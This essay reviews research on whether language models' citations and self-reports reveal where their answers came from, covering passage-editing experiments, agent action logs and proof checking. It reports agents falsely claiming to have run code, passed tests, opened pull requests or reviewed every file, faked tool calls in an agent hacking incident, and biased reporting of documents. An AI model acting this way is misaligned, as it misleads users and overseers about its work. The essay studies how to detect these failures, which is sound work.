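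In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. They took four words from the model's answer and added them to a retrieved passage it hadn't cited. They also checked how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words, and they didn't discard the changed answers. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia, the model cited the altered passage for the same claim in 145 of 1,123 cases (13%). On questions about web text, it did so in 2.9%. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers. These agents did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web questions.

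One of Khan and Bhuyan's examples shows a weakness in the method. The model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman episode that features the Joker, the model cited the summary instead. But the summary now appears to contain the answer, and the prompt included an instruction to use only the passages. They acknowledge that citing the summary could count as following instructions.

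These experiments also reveal little about where the answer came from, because the article about Ledger was available both times. But they show that models choose citations partly by matching words, which is a reason to doubt that a citation identifies the source of an answer.

### Changing what the source says

Abbas and colleagues tested where an answer came from by replacing a number in all the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967, so it was using them. When the altered passages gave 1952 as the year of *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model still answered 1977 and cited three of them, so that date came from memory.

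Such claims came from memory 1.2% of the time for the smallest of five Qwen models, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

These rates are much lower than 57%, but they measure something different, and they depend on how far the false number is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model is right to doubt a passage that puts a film in the wrong century, so the test partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible source. The rates are also sensitive to small mistakes in the setup. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, where the model could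 sometimes still read the true date. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Removing a source is simpler than rewriting it, but the result is harder to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used another passage that contained the same fact, or fallen back on memory only because the source was gone. Abbas and colleagues measured how much less likely the model's claim became when they removed one passage at a time. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this measure would identify the claim from memory 54–67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

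Showing that the model already knew the answer isn't enough either. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims without seeing any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

Causal tests can show that a source influenced an answer, but they need access to the model and careful preparation, and they mostly measure how often this happens for a type of question. Abbas and colleagues also tried to build a detector to flag individual claims that came from the model's memory. Even at its best, fewer than half of the claims it flagged had come from memory.

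### Recorded facts

To check a single recorded fact, a reader usually doesn't need to know how the model reached it. If the model answers from memory and its memory disagrees with the cited source, a good check of whether the source supports the claim will catch the mismatch. If the two agree, the source establishes the fact, whichever one the model used.

Abbas and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that entailment models couldn't tell apart claims made from memory and claims based on the passages. Their explanation is that the language model picks a source that agrees with its memory, which holds for ordinary sources but not for these altered passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory gave a number that appeared in the cited passage. The entailment model did not detect the mismatch, which a plain text search would have caught.

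A support check can also catch a model whose opinions affect how it reports a source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet accurately reported about 99% of documents whose claims it agreed with, but only 66.7% of those whose claims it disagreed with. When it reasoned step by step first, its accuracy on the documents it disagreed with fell to 10.3%, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. A reader could find these errors by comparing the report with the document, without knowing what caused them.

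Wallat and colleagues suggest that models list "model memory" as a source when they use it. This would be more informative than a misleading citation, but it would still be a self-report, and researchers would need the same experiments to check whether it was accurate.

Other kinds of claim leave more open, as these invented examples show:

| What the model writes | What can help settle it | What stays open |
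|---|---|---|
| "Drug A lowered blood pressure in this trial" | The trial report | Whether the trial was sound |
| "I read all twelve trial reports" | A log of what it opened | Whether it used what it read |
| "This formula holds for every dose" | A proof checker | Whether the formula describes the real drug |
| "Regulators will probably approve drug A" | The outcomes of many such forecasts | How far to trust this one now |
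| "The benefits outweigh the headaches" | The rates of both | How much each should count |
| "I found no contrary evidence" | A log of its searches | Whether such evidence exists |
| "I left out older patients to keep this short" | Experiments on suspected influences | The actual reason |

### Comparing what a model did with what it reports

A citation can't support a sentence such as "I ran the code", because no outside source describes what the model did. In 2025, the research organization Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed actions it hadn't taken. It claimed to have run code without having a tool to do so, and in one case it said it had used a MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT". When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with further inventions. Its explanations didn't help establish what had happened, but a list of its tool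 calls would have shown immediately that it had run no code.

Software that runs AI agents usually keeps such a list. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the session files of an agent program called OpenClaw, which record the name of each tool the agent calls, the instructions it gives the tool, the output, the time and whether there was an error.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' claims with logs of their actions. One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had never run a test, and its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes) when it had only inspected existing records.

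Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim. They gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit, and made sure all the files would fit in each model's input. A program counted a file as opened if the agent or one of its subagents had seen at least one line found only in that file. A model judge then read the final report and decided what the agent had claimed about its review.

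In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. The reports from those runs fell into three groups:

- 409 (52.8%) falsely claimed a complete review.
- 213 (27.5%) didn't mention that the review was incomplete.
- 152 (19.6%) admitted it.

The share that misled the user in one of the first two ways ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates for everyday work are probably lower.

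Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file still missed 32.4%. A log can establish that text reached the model, but not that the model read all of it carefully or used it. A log can therefore disprove the claim "I read the paper" but only partly confirm it.

The agent also must not be able to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking a log for missing entries against a second record that the agent doesn't write. In OpenClaw, for example, a separate log records the start and end of each tool call, and a call that appears there but not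 in the session file may indicate tampering. This check will still miss any action that neither record covers.

### Mathematical proofs

How a model reached its answer matters least in mathematics, where a program called a proof checker can test each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem holds whether a mathematician or a model found it, even if the model's account of how it found the proof is false.

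People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that the proof applies to a fluid under a smooth outside force. Whether this can happen without an outside force is a separate question. A checker would accept a valid proof of either result, so someone has to read the formal statement to see which one was proved.

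Checking the proof also does not show where it came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The theorem is true either way, but how OpenAI came to the method matters for deciding who deserves credit.

### Forecasts, values and reasons

Suppose a model gives drug A a 70% chance of approval next year and cites accurate figures on how often regulators approved similar drugs. The sources can support those figures, but not the inference from them to a 70% chance for this drug. The outcome won't settle whether 70% was right either, since even good 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten. If drugs given a 70% chance were actually approved only 50% of the time, it would take nearly 50 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until that many outcomes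 are known, a reader has to judge the model's reasoning, and needs to know whether the 70% came from the approval figures or from a guess that the user mentioned in the question. Experiments with planted hints show that models often fail to disclose influences like the user's guess.

A value judgement can't be checked, even later. If a model recommends drug A because a lower risk of stroke outweighs frequent headaches, trials can establish how often each occurs, but patients can reasonably disagree about how to weigh them. A reader can still check whether a patient's stated preference influenced the advice, but only by running the model again without that preference.

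The statement "I found no contrary evidence" combines a claim about what the model did with a claim about the world. A log can show which searches the model ran and which documents it opened, but not whether it missed evidence elsewhere. The model's report alone can't establish even the first claim because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the model stopped searching too early.

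A model's claims about its own reasons are the hardest to check. For example, a model might write that it left out the older patients to keep the answer short. A log may show that it had opened the page about them, which would rule out that it never saw the exception. But the model might have misread the page or favoured good news about the drug. An experiment can test one suspected reason at a time, such as by asking for a longer answer and checking whether it includes the older patients. If it does, length probably played a part, though other reasons may have too.

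The false claims of complete reviews raise the same difficulty. Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training may have rewarded convincing reports because the graders couldn't tell whether the agent had done the work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did the work, so training never distinguished doing it from claiming to have done it. The logs fit both explanations, although the first calls for better graders and the second for harder training tasks.

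OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with long, tedious ones, though the logs aren't enough to confirm this.

### When the route matters

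When a reader has a single finished answer and can verify it, there is a strong case for ignoring how the model reached it. No method can yet reliably reconstruct how a model produced a single claim, so requiring that as well would mean rejecting good answers.

The opposing argument is that people rarely use a model only once. Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer questions from its treatment guidelines, and 100 trial answers are correct and well supported. The model could have produced them all from memory if the guidelines matched what it had learned in training. The hospital would discover this when a guideline changed and the model kept recommending the old dose. Checking whether the current guidelines support each answer would catch the error, but only if someone did so every time and acted on the result.

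The hospital could find out beforehand by changing some doses in a test copy of the guidelines and seeing whether the answers change with them. The new doses would have to be plausible, because a model that rejects an absurd one may be behaving well. The test would also have to include the kinds of question the hospital expects in practice, since the rates in these experiments varied with the model, the subject and the size of the change. The results would give the hospital evidence about what the model will do with the next guideline, which 100 correct citations to the old one can't provide, though they wouldn't explain any particular answer.
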